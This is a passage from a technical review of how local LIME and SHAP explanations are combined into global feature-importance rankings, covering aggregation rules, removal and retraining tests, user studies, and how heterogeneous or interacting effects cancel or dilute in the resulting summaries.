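People who read a few explanations usually want to know about the whole model, so they generalise. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees that some strongly emotional words have high weights in a sentiment classifier and concludes that all such words do. Submodular pick encourages this inference because its selections are described as representative, although it favours explanations with unusual features.

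Showing more explanations may not correct the mistake. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. The participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when a question went beyond it, they often made a plausible assumption without noticing. Additional explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably change their minds. In an online study with 316 participants, a different chatbot told people why the current explanation could not support their conclusion, then offered one that answered the question. This significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Xuan and colleagues did not test picked sets, but a similar warning would be easy to add to one. For example, a note could tell readers that the selection ignores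 whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

More detail can also increase trust without improving understanding. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates, which were correct but useless for judging fairness. That group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and reported more trust in it than the group with the least information.

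The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, so the study does not show that LIME explanations would have misled anyone. It does limit what we can conclude from the 2016 classifier choice about faults that are easy to recognise. Most people would object to such a model using race and gender, yet only three participants partly identified what the predictions depended on, and nobody identified the full rule.

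## How are local weights combined into one importance score per feature, and which rule works best?

A global importance score gives each column of W one number, so a person can read a ranked list of features instead of a set of explanations. Such lists are common. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers from fields such as medicine, finance and retail, and all ten used a ranking by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work. *φ-Table* (2025) describes this ranking as the usual way to report SHAP values for a whole model, and notes that it leaves out direction, uncertainty, fidelity and stability.

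Combining local weights into one score requires deciding how a small effect on many inputs compares with a large effect on a few. This decision often makes little difference to the ranking in tabular data, where most explanations can give every feature a weight. But in text, most words are missing from most documents, so two reasonable rules can produce opposite rankings.

### Totals and averages

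In submodular pick, Ribeiro and colleagues use a root-sum score, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|). Mean absolute attribution divides the same column total by the number of explained inputs, n, instead of taking its square root:

Mean absolute attribution: Mⱼ = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|

For a given W, both scores rank the features identically because neither the square root nor the division by n changes the order. Only the lengths of the bars in a chart differ.

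van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, a paper usually known by its acronym GALE, spelled out what the root-sum score assumes. One assumption is that larger weights mean larger effects, even when the weights come from different explanations. The other is that a feature matters more if it occurs more often. They doubted the second assumption for text, because words such as "the" and "is" occur in almost every document and can build up a large total from tiny weights. As an alternative, they proposed averaging only over the explanations in which the feature has a non-zero weight:

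Average over occurrences: Aⱼ = Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| / (number of explanations with Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0)

Suppose a model classifies 100 customer reviews. The word "the" has a weight of 0.04 in all 100 local explanations, and "refund" has a weight of 0.6 in five of them and is absent from the rest.

| Rule | "the" | "refund" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-sum | √4 = 2.0 | √3 = 1.73 | "the" |
| Mean over all documents | 0.04 | 0.03 | "the" |
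| Mean over occurrences | 0.04 | 0.6 | "refund" |

Both averages are calculated correctly. The mean over all documents is the share of documents that contain the word multiplied by the word's average weight in those documents. That gives 100% × 0.04 = 0.04 for "the" and 5% × 0.6 = 0.03 for "refund". Reporting both factors would show that "refund" is rare but has a large weight when it appears, which neither average shows by itself.

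The weight of "the" may also be pure sampling noise. Suppose its true weight is zero, but LIME estimates it as +0.04 for half the documents and −0.04 for the other half. The signed weights average to zero, but the absolute weights average to 0.04. Running f on more altered copies for each explanation would reduce this second average, but explaining more documents would not. Averaging signed weights doesn't solve the problem in general, because real effects in opposite directions also cancel, as the weights for age did in the loan example.

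Averaging over occurrences has the opposite weakness, because it can rank rare features too high. A surname that appears in one review with a weight of 0.7 outranks "refund", even though it affects only one prediction. The limit of K features per explanation makes this worse. With K = 6, "delivery" might occur in 200 reviews but enter only four explanations, with a weight of about 0.3 in each. Its average is about 0.3, because the formula leaves out the 196 reviews in which six other words mattered more. Averaging is also suitable only if a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that this can fail when a word matters a lot for one class and very little in documents of other classes.

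### Separating frequent words from influential ones

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, looked for a rule that would rank both "the" and the one-off surname low. They worked with Anchors, a method LIME's inventors published in 2018. A word is an anchor in a document if f's prediction almost always stays the same when that word is kept and a language model randomly replaces other words. Each occurrence of a word therefore either is or isn't an anchor, and the method's errors appear as false anchors.

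Their rule assumes that a word flagged as an anchor is a genuine one with probability α, and that the false ones follow the same frequencies as ordinary words. Estimating how often each word is a genuine anchor leads to this score:

qⱼ = (1/α) · (word j's share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) · (word j's share of all non-anchors)

In an invented collection with 100 anchors and 9,900 other words, and with α set to 0.5, three words could come out as follows:

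| Word | Occurrences | Times an anchor | Share of occurrences that are anchors | Score q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "refund" | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| a surname | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

Counting anchors scores "the" and "refund" equally, and averaging over occurrences scores the surname and "refund" equally. The score q ranks "refund" above both, but it still ranks "the" above the surname, and the result depends on α, which the user has to choose.

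Mor and colleagues also sped up building the list. Running the released Anchors code on 10,000 documents took almost two days, and still took more than an hour after they optimised it. Someone who wants only the top few words can skip any word that could not enter the list even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors, and this alone cut the running time by 30 to 40%. Combining this with other shortcuts, such as letting the language model choose from 50 candidate replacements per word instead of 500, made the computation up to 30 times faster with a very small loss of quality.

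### Features that matter to one class

When f sorts documents into many classes, a word can get a high total by appearing in documents of every class without helping to tell them apart. The homogeneity-weighted score in GALE reduces the scores of such words. For each class c, it takes the square root of the word's total weight in the documents that f assigns to c, and divides by the sum of these roots over all classes. The resulting shares p add up to 1, and their entropy measures how evenly the word is spread:

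Hⱼ = −Σ_c p_cⱼ · log p_cⱼ

The score is the root-sum score multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1:

(1 − (Hⱼ − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)) · Iⱼ

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any feature. In the review example, suppose f labels 50 reviews as complaints and 50 as praise, and "refund" appears only in complaints. Then "the" has the highest possible entropy for two classes and a score of 0, while "refund" has an entropy of 0 and keeps its full score of 1.73. A surname that appears only once also has an entropy of 0, but it stays low in the ranking because its root-sum score is small.

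The factor can remove too much, because the feature with the highest entropy always gets a score of exactly zero, however large its weights are. A credit model may rely on income both when it approves and when it refuses, and this rule would rank income lower because its importance is spread evenly across the two outcomes. The factor also depends on class sizes. If f labelled 90 reviews as complaints and 10 as praise, "the" would have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and would look somewhat specific to complaints even though its weight is the same in every review.

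A more direct way to see what matters for a class is to compute a separate list for each one. Every rule has a class-specific version that uses only the explanations of inputs that f assigns to that class. For the root-sum score, this is:

I_cⱼ = √(Σ |Wᵢⱼ|), summed over the inputs i that f assigns to class c

The average over occurrences changes in the same way, and its denominator counts only occurrences in class c. The homogeneity-weighted version uses the class total but still calculates its factor over all classes, since a single class has no spread to measure. In the review example, the root-sum scores for the complaints class would be 1.73 for "refund" and √2, or 1.41, for "the", so "refund" would move to the top without any other correction.

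A feature can have a high score for a class even when it counts against that class. If a post contains the word "atheist" but f still assigns it to Christianity, the word may have a large negative weight in the explanation. The formula takes the absolute value of that weight and adds it to the word's score for Christianity. Showing the average sign beside each score would reveal this.

### Weighting by each explanation's total

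Weights from different explanations may not be comparable, because their size depends on the number of features in the explanation and on the prediction. van der Linden and colleagues noted this problem but left it alone. *NormLime* addresses it by weighting each local weight by its share of the explanation:

Sⱼ = average of |Wᵢⱼ| · (|Wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|), over the explanations with Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0

A weight of 0.2 counts as 0.1 in an explanation whose absolute weights add up to 0.4, because it makes up half of that total. It counts as only 0.02 if the total is 2.0. The rule strongly favours large weights because it squares the local weight in the numerator. If the absolute weights in every review add up to 1, "the" scores 0.0016 and "refund" scores 0.36, a ratio of 225, compared with 15 for the plain average over occurrences. A word that occurs only once can still score highly if its weight is large,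 because this rule also averages over occurrences.

The paper misstates the LIME score that it sets out to improve. It gives a feature's global importance as the L2 norm of its column, √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ²), which squares each weight before adding. LIME's original formula adds the absolute weights without squaring them. This difference can reverse a ranking. The L2 norm ranks "refund" (1.34) above "the" (0.4), whereas LIME's original formula ranks "the" first. Anyone who compares a new rule with "LIME" should therefore check which formula the comparison used.

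### Testing a ranking by removing words

Researchers can query f, so they can test a ranking by deleting the highest-ranked features and measuring how far the output falls. Van der Linden and colleagues did this with two neural networks. The first was an LSTM, which reads text word by word. It labelled sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. The second, a convolutional network, sorted posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection into its 20 topics with about 75% accuracy.

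They explained every test document with LIME, built the global rankings, and then deleted words from each document in the order of the global ranking. Their measure averages the drop in the probability of the predicted class over all the steps:

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · Σₖ (f(original) − f(document without its top k words)), for k from 0 to K

K is the number of words deleted, and the researchers average the result over all documents. If f gives a review a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.5 after the first deletion and 0.4 after the second, the drops are 0, 0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.3. Deleting the same two words in the other order might produce drops of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.2. A good ranking puts the influential words first, so its curve starts steeply.

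With up to 20 words deleted from each sentence and up to 50 from each post, deleting words in root-sum order did only slightly better than deleting them in random order. Its curve started no more steeply than the random one, so its top-ranked words had no more effect on f than randomly chosen words. Both alternatives did clearly better. The average over occurrences was slightly ahead on the two-class sentiment task, and the homogeneity-weighted score was ahead by more on the 20 topics. van der Linden and colleagues suggest that this is because an explanation for two classes covers both, since evidence against one is evidence for the other. With 20 classes, an explanation covers only the predicted class, so small weights in posts about other topics can lower the average of a word that is decisive for hockey posts.

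Lists of the top ten words per class showed a similar pattern. The root-sum lists mixed meaningful words with common words and punctuation marks. Averaging over occurrences produced meaningful words, but they formed distinct groups for only a minority of topics, while the homogeneity-weighted words did so for most.

This is good evidence against using root-sum totals to rank words, but weaker evidence about which alternative is best. The researchers tested the rankings on the same documents they used to build them. If a word occurs in only one document, its average weight equals its local weight there, so for rare words the test partly checks whether LIME ranked the words of each document correctly. A fairer test would build the ranking from some documents and delete words from others.

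The design of the test also favours ranking rare words with large weights above common words with small ones. In the review example, assume that deleting a word lowers f by exactly its weight, and that one word is deleted from each review. If "refund" ranks first, it is deleted from the five reviews that contain it and "the" is deleted from the other 95, for an average drop of 0.068. If "the" ranks first, it is deleted from every review and the average drop is only 0.04, so "refund" should come first.

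Mor and colleagues use a version in which the researcher chooses one short list of words and deletes only those, so documents that contain none of them stay unchanged. With a list of one word, deleting "the" now produces an average drop of 0.04 and deleting "refund" a drop of 0.03, which reverses the ranking even though the model and weights are the same. In a spam-detection task, their own rule found a list within a few seconds that scored better on this measure than those found using totals or averages in ten minutes. Their test is suited to finding the few words with the most influence over the whole collection, while GALE's is suited to finding a ranking that also works inside each document.

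Every version of the removal test can also misjudge a word's influence. Deleting a review's most important words may leave text unlike anything in f's training data, so the fall in f's output can partly reflect the broken text. If a review says both "refund" and "money back", deleting either one may leave the prediction unchanged because the other remains, and the test will then understate the influence of both.

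### Votes and retraining

*NormLIME* reports two other kinds of test, both on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The first was a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, restricted to people with graduate degrees. Each question showed four images that summarised what a network with 99% accuracy relied on to recognise a particular digit. Respondents chose the image they thought best highlighted the pixels that distinguish that digit from the other nine. The images came from NormLIME, LIME, SmoothGrad and VarGrad. The last two methods measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel across noisy copies of an image, and the researchers averaged their results over ten images per digit.

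After they discarded careless responses, 83 people remained, each with 20 votes:

| Method | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NormLIME | 939 | 57% |
| LIME | 438 | 26% |
| VarGrad | 151 | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 132 | 8% |

The preference is far too strong to be chance, but respondents never saw the network's outputs, so they could judge only whether an image matched their own idea of what makes a 4 look like a 4. If the network had relied on a stray mark in a corner, an accurate map would have highlighted that corner, and respondents would probably have preferred a different map. The instructions also included an example of pixels that a good image of a 4 might highlight.

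It is also unclear how far the survey tested LIME's own score, because for the LIME option the researchers refer to their L2 formula, which differs from the original. They say they showed only pixels with a positive score, but neither their LIME formula nor their NormLIME formula can produce a negative one, so the code must have handled signs in a way the formulas don't show.

In a second, more objective test, the researchers ranked the features, removed the least important ones, retrained the network on the rest, and recorded how much its error rose, averaged over five runs. NormLIME matched or beat the best alternatives when up to half the pixels were removed. Removing exactly half added no error with either NormLIME's or SHAP's ranking. Once 60% or more of the pixels were gone, SHAP and LIME both did better than NormLIME, even though people had preferred NormLIME's ranking.

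NormLIME did better on the features from the network's second convolutional layer. Removing 30% of these and retraining raised accuracy from 99.06% to 99.31%. Removing 90% according to NormLIME's ranking increased error by 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for LIME and at least 1.25 for the other methods.

Retraining avoids the problem of broken inputs, because the new network learns from images that lack the same pixels. But it measures whether the task requires those pixels, not whether f uses them. If two neighbouring pixels carry the same information and f uses only one of them, a network retrained without that pixel can learn to use the other. The test will then show no drop in performance, even though f relied on the removed pixel. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) studies the separate problem of whether a low score makes it safe to drop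 a feature.

### Tables of data

The fullest comparison on tables is a master's thesis from Kaunas University of Technology, by Zokaitytė (2025), in *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas* (a study of aggregated LIME for explaining classifiers globally). She used data on diabetes risk, German credit applications and forest cover, and trained two models on each dataset: a logistic regression, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The logistic regressions provide a benchmark that the text experiments lacked, because their coefficients show how much each feature matters. She compared each ranking with the coefficients by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated:

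| Rule | Diabetes | Credit | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-sum | 0.974 | 0.755 | 0.315 |
| Mean over occurrences | 0.974 | 0.755 | 0.315 |
| NormLIME | 0.981 | 0.700 | 0.298 |
| Homogeneity-weighted | 0.475 | 0.670 | 0.390 |

Root-sum and the average over occurrences give identical results because the local models were ridge regressions, which shrink weights but almost never set them to exactly zero. Every feature therefore occurs in every explanation, so averaging divides all the scores by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. "The" and "refund" cannot switch places in such a table.

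The average and root-sum scores still differ in size. On the diabetes data, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the scores and the coefficients was 0.037 for the average and 0.101 for root-sum. A distance of 0 means that the scores and coefficients divide importance among the features in the same proportions. Because the square root narrows the gaps between features, a bar chart of root-sum scores can understate the differences in importance even when the bars are in the right order.

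Homogeneity weighting did best on the 20 newsgroup topics but worst on the diabetes data, probably because it penalises features, such as blood pressure, that matter for people on both sides of the decision. It was also the least stable rule. When Zokaitytė repeated the explanations of the XGBoost credit model, the overlap between the top-ten lists was 0.40 for homogeneity weighting, 0.74 for the average and 0.85 for NormLIME, where 1 means identical lists.

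Combining explanations removes much of LIME's randomness. For the XGBoost forest model, repeated explanations of the same input had a top-ten overlap of 0.30, while repeated global lists based on the average had an overlap of 0.89. These stable lists can still be inaccurate. The local models had an average R² of 0.38, so they missed most of the variation in f around each input, and averaging cannot correct an error they all share.

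Zokaitytė tried to improve the rules by giving more influence to explanations that fit f well:

R²-weighted mean: Σᵢ Rᵢ² · |Wᵢⱼ| / Σᵢ Rᵢ²

This weighting uses a number that the LIME package records but does not use in its selection. It slightly reduced the distance from the true coefficients, from 0.037 to 0.034 on the diabetes data and by less than 0.001 on the other two datasets. But because local linear models fit best where f is nearly linear, features that matter mainly where f is strongly curved will lose influence.

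Another of her rules replaces the average with the most common size of a feature's weight, estimated from a smoothed histogram. Combined with R² weighting, it had the highest rank correlation on the forest data (0.430) and the credit data (0.769), but not on the diabetes data (0.910). The rule reflects typical inputs and ignores unusual ones, so it would give "refund" a score of zero if absent words counted as zeros.

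She also ran a removal test, replacing the highest-ranked features with their average values and recording how often the model was then wrong. For the logistic regression on credit data, removing features in a random order caused more errors than following any of the rules. This probably reflects the model's poor accuracy more than the quality of the rankings. The model was right on 67% of the test cases, while always predicting low risk would have been right on 70%, so removing its features hardly hurts its accuracy, whatever the order. On the forest data, a random order also beat every rule except the one based on the most common weight, even though the logistic regression did much better than guessing there.

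In the same test, Zokaitytė also computed root-sum scores from only five explanations, chosen by submodular pick. The resulting rankings for two of the three XGBoost models were no better than random. On the credit data, for example, the average error rate during the removal was 45% with scores from all the explanations and 34% with scores from five, the same as with a random order. A few picked explanations may be worth reading individually, but they are a poor sample for calculating importance.

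### Using more than one statistic

Okeson and colleagues question whether any single number per feature is enough. They work with SHAP values, and compare mean absolute attribution with three other ways of summarising a column:

- **Range:** the largest value in the column minus the smallest, with signs kept.
- **Typical range:** the 95th percentile minus the 5th percentile, again with signs kept.
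- **Frequency in the top three:** the share of inputs for which the feature has one of the three largest absolute values.

The range picks out features that matter a great deal for at least one input, and a single outlier is enough to produce a high score. The typical range ignores the most extreme values, so a feature scores well only if it affects a sizeable group of inputs. The frequency in the top three is the share of inputs for which a feature ranks among the three most important, and it ignores how large the effects are. In the review example, with absent words counted as zeros, "the" has a range of 0 because its weight never changes, and "refund" has a range of 0.6. The typical range of "refund" is only about 0.03, since the five reviews that contain it lie right at the 5% cut-off. It would be in the top three for at most 5% of reviews.

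On a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, different rules ranked the features differently. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution (0.73), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean (0.43) but was in the top three for 34%. Someone who read only the standard chart could easily think capital gain matters for most people. Capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. In a second model, which predicts the risk of death from health survey data, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count had a large typical range. The effect of the red count may therefore come from a few outliers.

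Seven of the ten developers joined a further study. Each saw the standard ranking for one of these models and described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist, and what they would check next. They then saw all four rankings and answered again. Most had based their first answers on three to five top features, and the additional rankings made them less sure. One said the new charts had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is", and another no longer knew which ranking to trust.

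Five of the seven participants looked for features whose position changed between rankings and tried to find out why. One traced the high mean of capital gain to outliers. Another, prompted by the frequency ranking, found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is almost certainly a data error. Several participants worried about the time such checks would take, and one admitted that it would be easy to skip them under pressure in industry.

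These benefits are plausible, but the study did not measure whether the second answers were more accurate than the first. Everyone saw the standard ranking first, so some of the new doubts may have come from spending longer with the model. The participants were experienced users, and the charts of individual SHAP values they had from the start already contained the same information. Yet they didn't act on it until they saw it condensed into rankings that disagreed.

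Rankings cannot show features acting together, because each score describes only one feature. Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Importance*, planted known patterns in synthetic data and found that LIME's top rules included relevant features but did not show that those features rose and fell together.

### The local method can matter as much as the rule

The same rule can produce different rankings when applied to LIME weights and to SHAP values. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared the two on a credit-risk model with 17 features, using explanations of 100 test cases. The global rankings shared eight of their top ten features, but the order of those eight agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43 that could be due to chance. LIME's most important feature, whether the borrower owns a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

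The definitions of the two scores could produce a gap like this without any error in either. Suppose owning a home lowers the predicted risk by 0.2 for everyone, and one borrower in ten owns a home. When LIME treats ownership as a category, it compares the borrower's own status with the other one, so the weight is −0.2 for owners and +0.2 for everyone else, and the mean absolute weight is 0.2. SHAP compares each borrower with the average, so owners get −0.18 and the rest get +0.02, for a mean absolute value of 0.036. LIME's average measures how much a prediction would change if the feature changed, while SHAP's measures how much the feature makes predictions differ in the actual population. These can be very different for a rare yes-or-no feature.

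In the same study, the top five of the 17 features by SHAP accounted for 67.4% of the total attribution, and it took eight to reach 80%. A chart of only the top five would have left out about a third of the attribution, so it helps to print the cumulative share beside the ranking.

Agreement between methods is only limited evidence that they are right, because they may share a flaw, such as querying f on combinations of features that never occur in real data. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), which splits a model's output into the effects of single features and of their combinations, found rank correlations of at least 0.76 between its global rankings and SHAP-based ones on five datasets. It cautions that this agreement does not establish accuracy against a known correct explanation.

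## What goes wrong when a feature's effect differs across the data?

A single score describes a feature well if the feature's local weights are similar for every input. But a feature may raise f for some inputs and lower it for others, or affect only a small group of them. When a feature's local effect varies like this, which is called heterogeneity, the score depends heavily on the averaging rule and on which inputs are included.

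A small function shows the problem without any sampling noise:

f = s·x₁ + 0.5·x₂

We can read f as a building's electricity use compared with a normal day, where x₁ is the outdoor temperature and x₂ is the number of people inside, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The feature s is +1 for a building with air conditioning and −1 for one with electric heating, so a warmer day raises electricity use in the first type and lowers it in the second. Suppose half the buildings are of each type, all three features are independent, and x₁ and x₂ are uniformly distributed.

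### Two averages of the same weights

Suppose also that each local surrogate uses only altered copies with the same s as the original building, and that LIME's binning is off. The weights are then the slopes of f:

| | Temperature (x₁) | People (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with air conditioning | +1 | +0.5 |
| Buildings with electric heating | −1 | +0.5 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute weight | 1 | 0.5 |

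The temperature term, s·x₁, accounts for 80% of the variance of f, because its variance is 1/3 and that of 0.5·x₂ is 1/12. Yet anyone who saw only the signed means would conclude that temperature is irrelevant. A single linear model fitted to all the data would also give temperature a slope of zero.

The mean absolute weight correctly ranks temperature first, but it would be the same if f were x₁ + 0.5·x₂, so that a warmer day raised consumption everywhere. The root-sum score, the average over occurrences and NormLIME's score all use absolute weights, so they don't distinguish these two functions either.

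In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) use local scores to decide which parts of long recordings to keep when training a slower model. They rank the features once by the absolute value of the mean signed score and once by the mean absolute score, and keep only those near the top of both lists. They chose this rule to play down features with mixed signs, which they regard as uncertain. They could discard 80–90% of each of their datasets with little loss of accuracy. On the electricity function, though, this rule would discard temperature, whose mixed signs reflect a regular effect.

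The signed mean is also informative only if the weights are slopes. If f is linear and its features are independent, a feature's SHAP values and its binned LIME weights both average to zero over the data, even though the feature's effect never changes.

Taking absolute SHAP values doesn't fully solve the problem here. If the calculation reveals the temperature before the type of building, the expected output doesn't change, because s could equally be +1 or −1. If it reveals the temperature afterwards, the output changes by s·x₁. Temperature therefore gets half of s·x₁, and the type of building gets the other half. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for temperature, the type of building and the number of people alike. A bar chart would show three equal bars, although temperature and the type of building together produce most of the variation in f.

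### Submodular pick misses the reversal too

Submodular pick shows whole explanations with their signs intact, but it can still miss a difference in a feature's effect. It chooses explanations using absolute weights and gives credit only for features not already shown. With 1,000 explained buildings, the columns of absolute weights add up to 1,000 and 500, giving importance scores of 31.6 and 22.4. Every explanation contains both features, so the first pick gains the full 54.0 points and every later pick gains nothing.

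All the remaining candidates tie, so the reversal appears only by chance. If the software breaks ties at random, five explanations will include both types of building 15 times out of 16. If only 5% of the buildings had electric heating, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five explanations was for such a building. The variant that counts each feature at its largest absolute weight doesn't help, because that weight is 1 in every explanation.

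One possible fix is to give each feature two columns, one for positive weights and one for negative weights. After the algorithm picks an air-conditioned building, a building with electric heating would then add 22.4 points for the negative effect of temperature, and the algorithm would pick it second. This works only with slopes, because binned weights often have both signs even where the effect is constant.

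### How interactions make an effect vary

The effect of temperature varies because it interacts with the type of building. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, adopt a standard definition, under which two features interact if the slope of f in one of them changes with the value of the other. If x₁ doesn't interact with anything, f splits into two parts:

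f(x) = g(x₁) + h(all other features)

The slope in x₁ is then g′(x₁), as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) explain in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. It depends only on x₁, so inputs with the same x₁ have the same slope. If two buildings have the same temperature but different slopes, f must contain an interaction.

Slopes can also vary because f is curved. If f were x₁², its slope would run from −2 to +2 and average zero without any interaction. A plot of the slopes against x₁ would show that curvature explains the variation, because the slopes would all lie on one line. With an interaction, the plot would show different slopes at the same value of x₁.

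*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures heterogeneity in a way that separates these two causes. It takes the variance of the local effects at each value of the feature, averages these variances over all values, and takes the square root. Curvature adds nothing to the result because it doesn't make effects differ at the same value. For the slopes in the electricity example, the result is 1 for temperature and 0 for the number of people.

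Trained models show the same pattern. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 observations in which one feature had a slope of −5 or +5, depending on whether another feature was negative or positive. They fitted a boosted tree model and drew its partial dependence plot, which shows the average output of f as one feature changes and the others keep their observed values. The curve was nearly flat, which suggests that the feature has no association with the prediction, a conclusion they call "plainly wrong". When they drew a separate curve for each observation, some rose and others fell steeply. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, got the same result from a random forest trained on data with slopes of −6 and +6.

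Effects can also partly cancel in real data, though such data are rarely so symmetrical. Goldstein and colleagues also examined a random forest that predicts home prices in Boston's census tracts. On average, the age of the homes hardly affected the prediction. But the individual curves diverged by up to about 14% of the range of prices, and colouring them by the number of rooms suggested a reason. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts with more rooms per home than the median, and to fall with age in the others.

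Herbinger and colleagues call this loss of information aggregation bias. In their example, a model predicts hourly bicycle rentals, and the hour affects the prediction differently on working days than on other days. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of day shows the difference, and several methods search for such splits automatically.

### Cancellation, dilution and dependence on the sample

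A summary can mislead in three ways when effects differ, and each one needs a different check.

In the electricity function, effects with opposite signs offset each other, which is called cancellation. Even partial cancellation can distort the ranking of features. If 70% of the buildings had air conditioning, temperature would have a signed mean of 0.4 and rank below the number of people, at 0.5, even though its slope is twice as steep in every building. Averaging absolute values prevents cancellation but removes the direction of the effect.

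Dilution occurs when a strong effect in a small group is averaged with weak effects elsewhere. Suppose temperature matters only in greenhouses, where its slope is 2, and greenhouses make up 5% of the buildings. Both the signed mean and the mean absolute weight are then 0.1. That is a fifth of the score for the number of people, even though temperature's effect inside a greenhouse is four times as strong. Taking absolute values doesn't help because the weights don't have conflicting signs. Averaging over non-zero weights gives the correct slope of 2, but only if the other weights are exactly zero. If sampling noise gives the other buildings a weight of 0.01 each, that average falls to 0.11.

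The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* has a milder example. Its models use body measurements to predict whether a penguin is female, and over all the data, heavier penguins are less likely to be female. Separate plots for each species show the same pattern for Adelie and Gentoo penguins, but weight makes little difference for Chinstraps. The overall curve mixes a clear effect in two species with almost none in the third.

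Finally, when groups differ, the summary depends on how many inputs come from each. For the same model, the signed mean for temperature is 0.6 if 80% of the explained buildings have air conditioning and −0.6 if 20% do. Mean absolute weights can shift too. In a farming district where 40% of the buildings are greenhouses, temperature would score 0.8 instead of 0.1 and move from second place to first.

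The table compares these cases and adds the standard deviation of the slopes, which needs no further queries to f:

| Slope of temperature | Signed mean | Mean absolute weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 in 50% of buildings, −1 in 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 in 80%, −1 in 20% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| +2 in 5%, 0 in 95% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| +2 in 40%, 0 in 60% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| +0.5 in every building | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

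A standard deviation larger than the signed mean is a good reason to look at the individual weights. A histogram of the column will usually show whether the cause is a reversal or a small group, which these two statistics can't show on their own.

Even a representative sample adds some random error. If the population has equal numbers of both building types, a signed mean will typically be off by about 0.1 over 100 randomly chosen buildings and by about 0.03 over 1,000. Molnar and colleagues recommend recomputing global summaries on repeated samples and reporting the spread. The spread shows the random error, but not whether the data came from the wrong district.

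The composition of the data can affect each SHAP value even before averaging. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) simulated three groups of patients and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of the smallest group. In one dataset, the outcome was X₁ + 0.2·X₂ for everyone. In the other, it was X₁ − 0.05·X₁·X₂ for one of the two larger groups, but the formula for the explained patient's group was unchanged. That patient's SHAP value for X₂ changed from positive to negative, while LIME's weights were more consistent. The same happened when the researchers explained the exact formulas instead of trained neural networks, so training errors can't account for it.

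### Cancellation inside a single local fit

So far, each local surrogate has used copies with the same s. But LIME's default version for tabular data redraws every feature, including s, so about half the copies of an air-conditioned building have electric heating.

Suppose the copies with the opposite s carry a share p of the total weight in the regression. The linear model has only one slope for temperature, but the unchanged copies need a slope of +1 and the flipped copies need −1. Least squares gives the weighted average:

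slope of x₁ = (1 − p)·(+1) + p·(−1) = 1 − 2p

For a building with electric heating, the slope has the same size but the opposite sign. At p = 0.1, the local slopes are +0.8 and −0.8, and temperature still has the largest mean absolute weight. At p = 0.25, it ties with the number of people. At p = 0.5, temperature's weight is zero in every explanation, and no method of combining the explanations can recover its effect because the information is no longer in W.

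The default settings come close to this. With three features, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a weight of 0.80 to a copy that differs from the original only in s, and a weight of 1 to an identical copy. Flipped copies then carry 0.80/1.80, or 44%, of the weight, and the slope shrinks from 1 to 0.11. With ten features, the slope would shrink to 0.03, because the default bandwidth grows with the number of features.

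The formula for functions that multiply features together shows that binning doesn't correct the ranking. With four bins each for temperature and the number of people, the mean absolute weights are about 0.07 for temperature, 0.06 for the type of building and 0.33 for the number of people. Temperature and building type rank last, although together they produce 80% of the variance. The R² of the local models would be a useful warning here, since they explain at most about a fifth of the variation in f among the copies.

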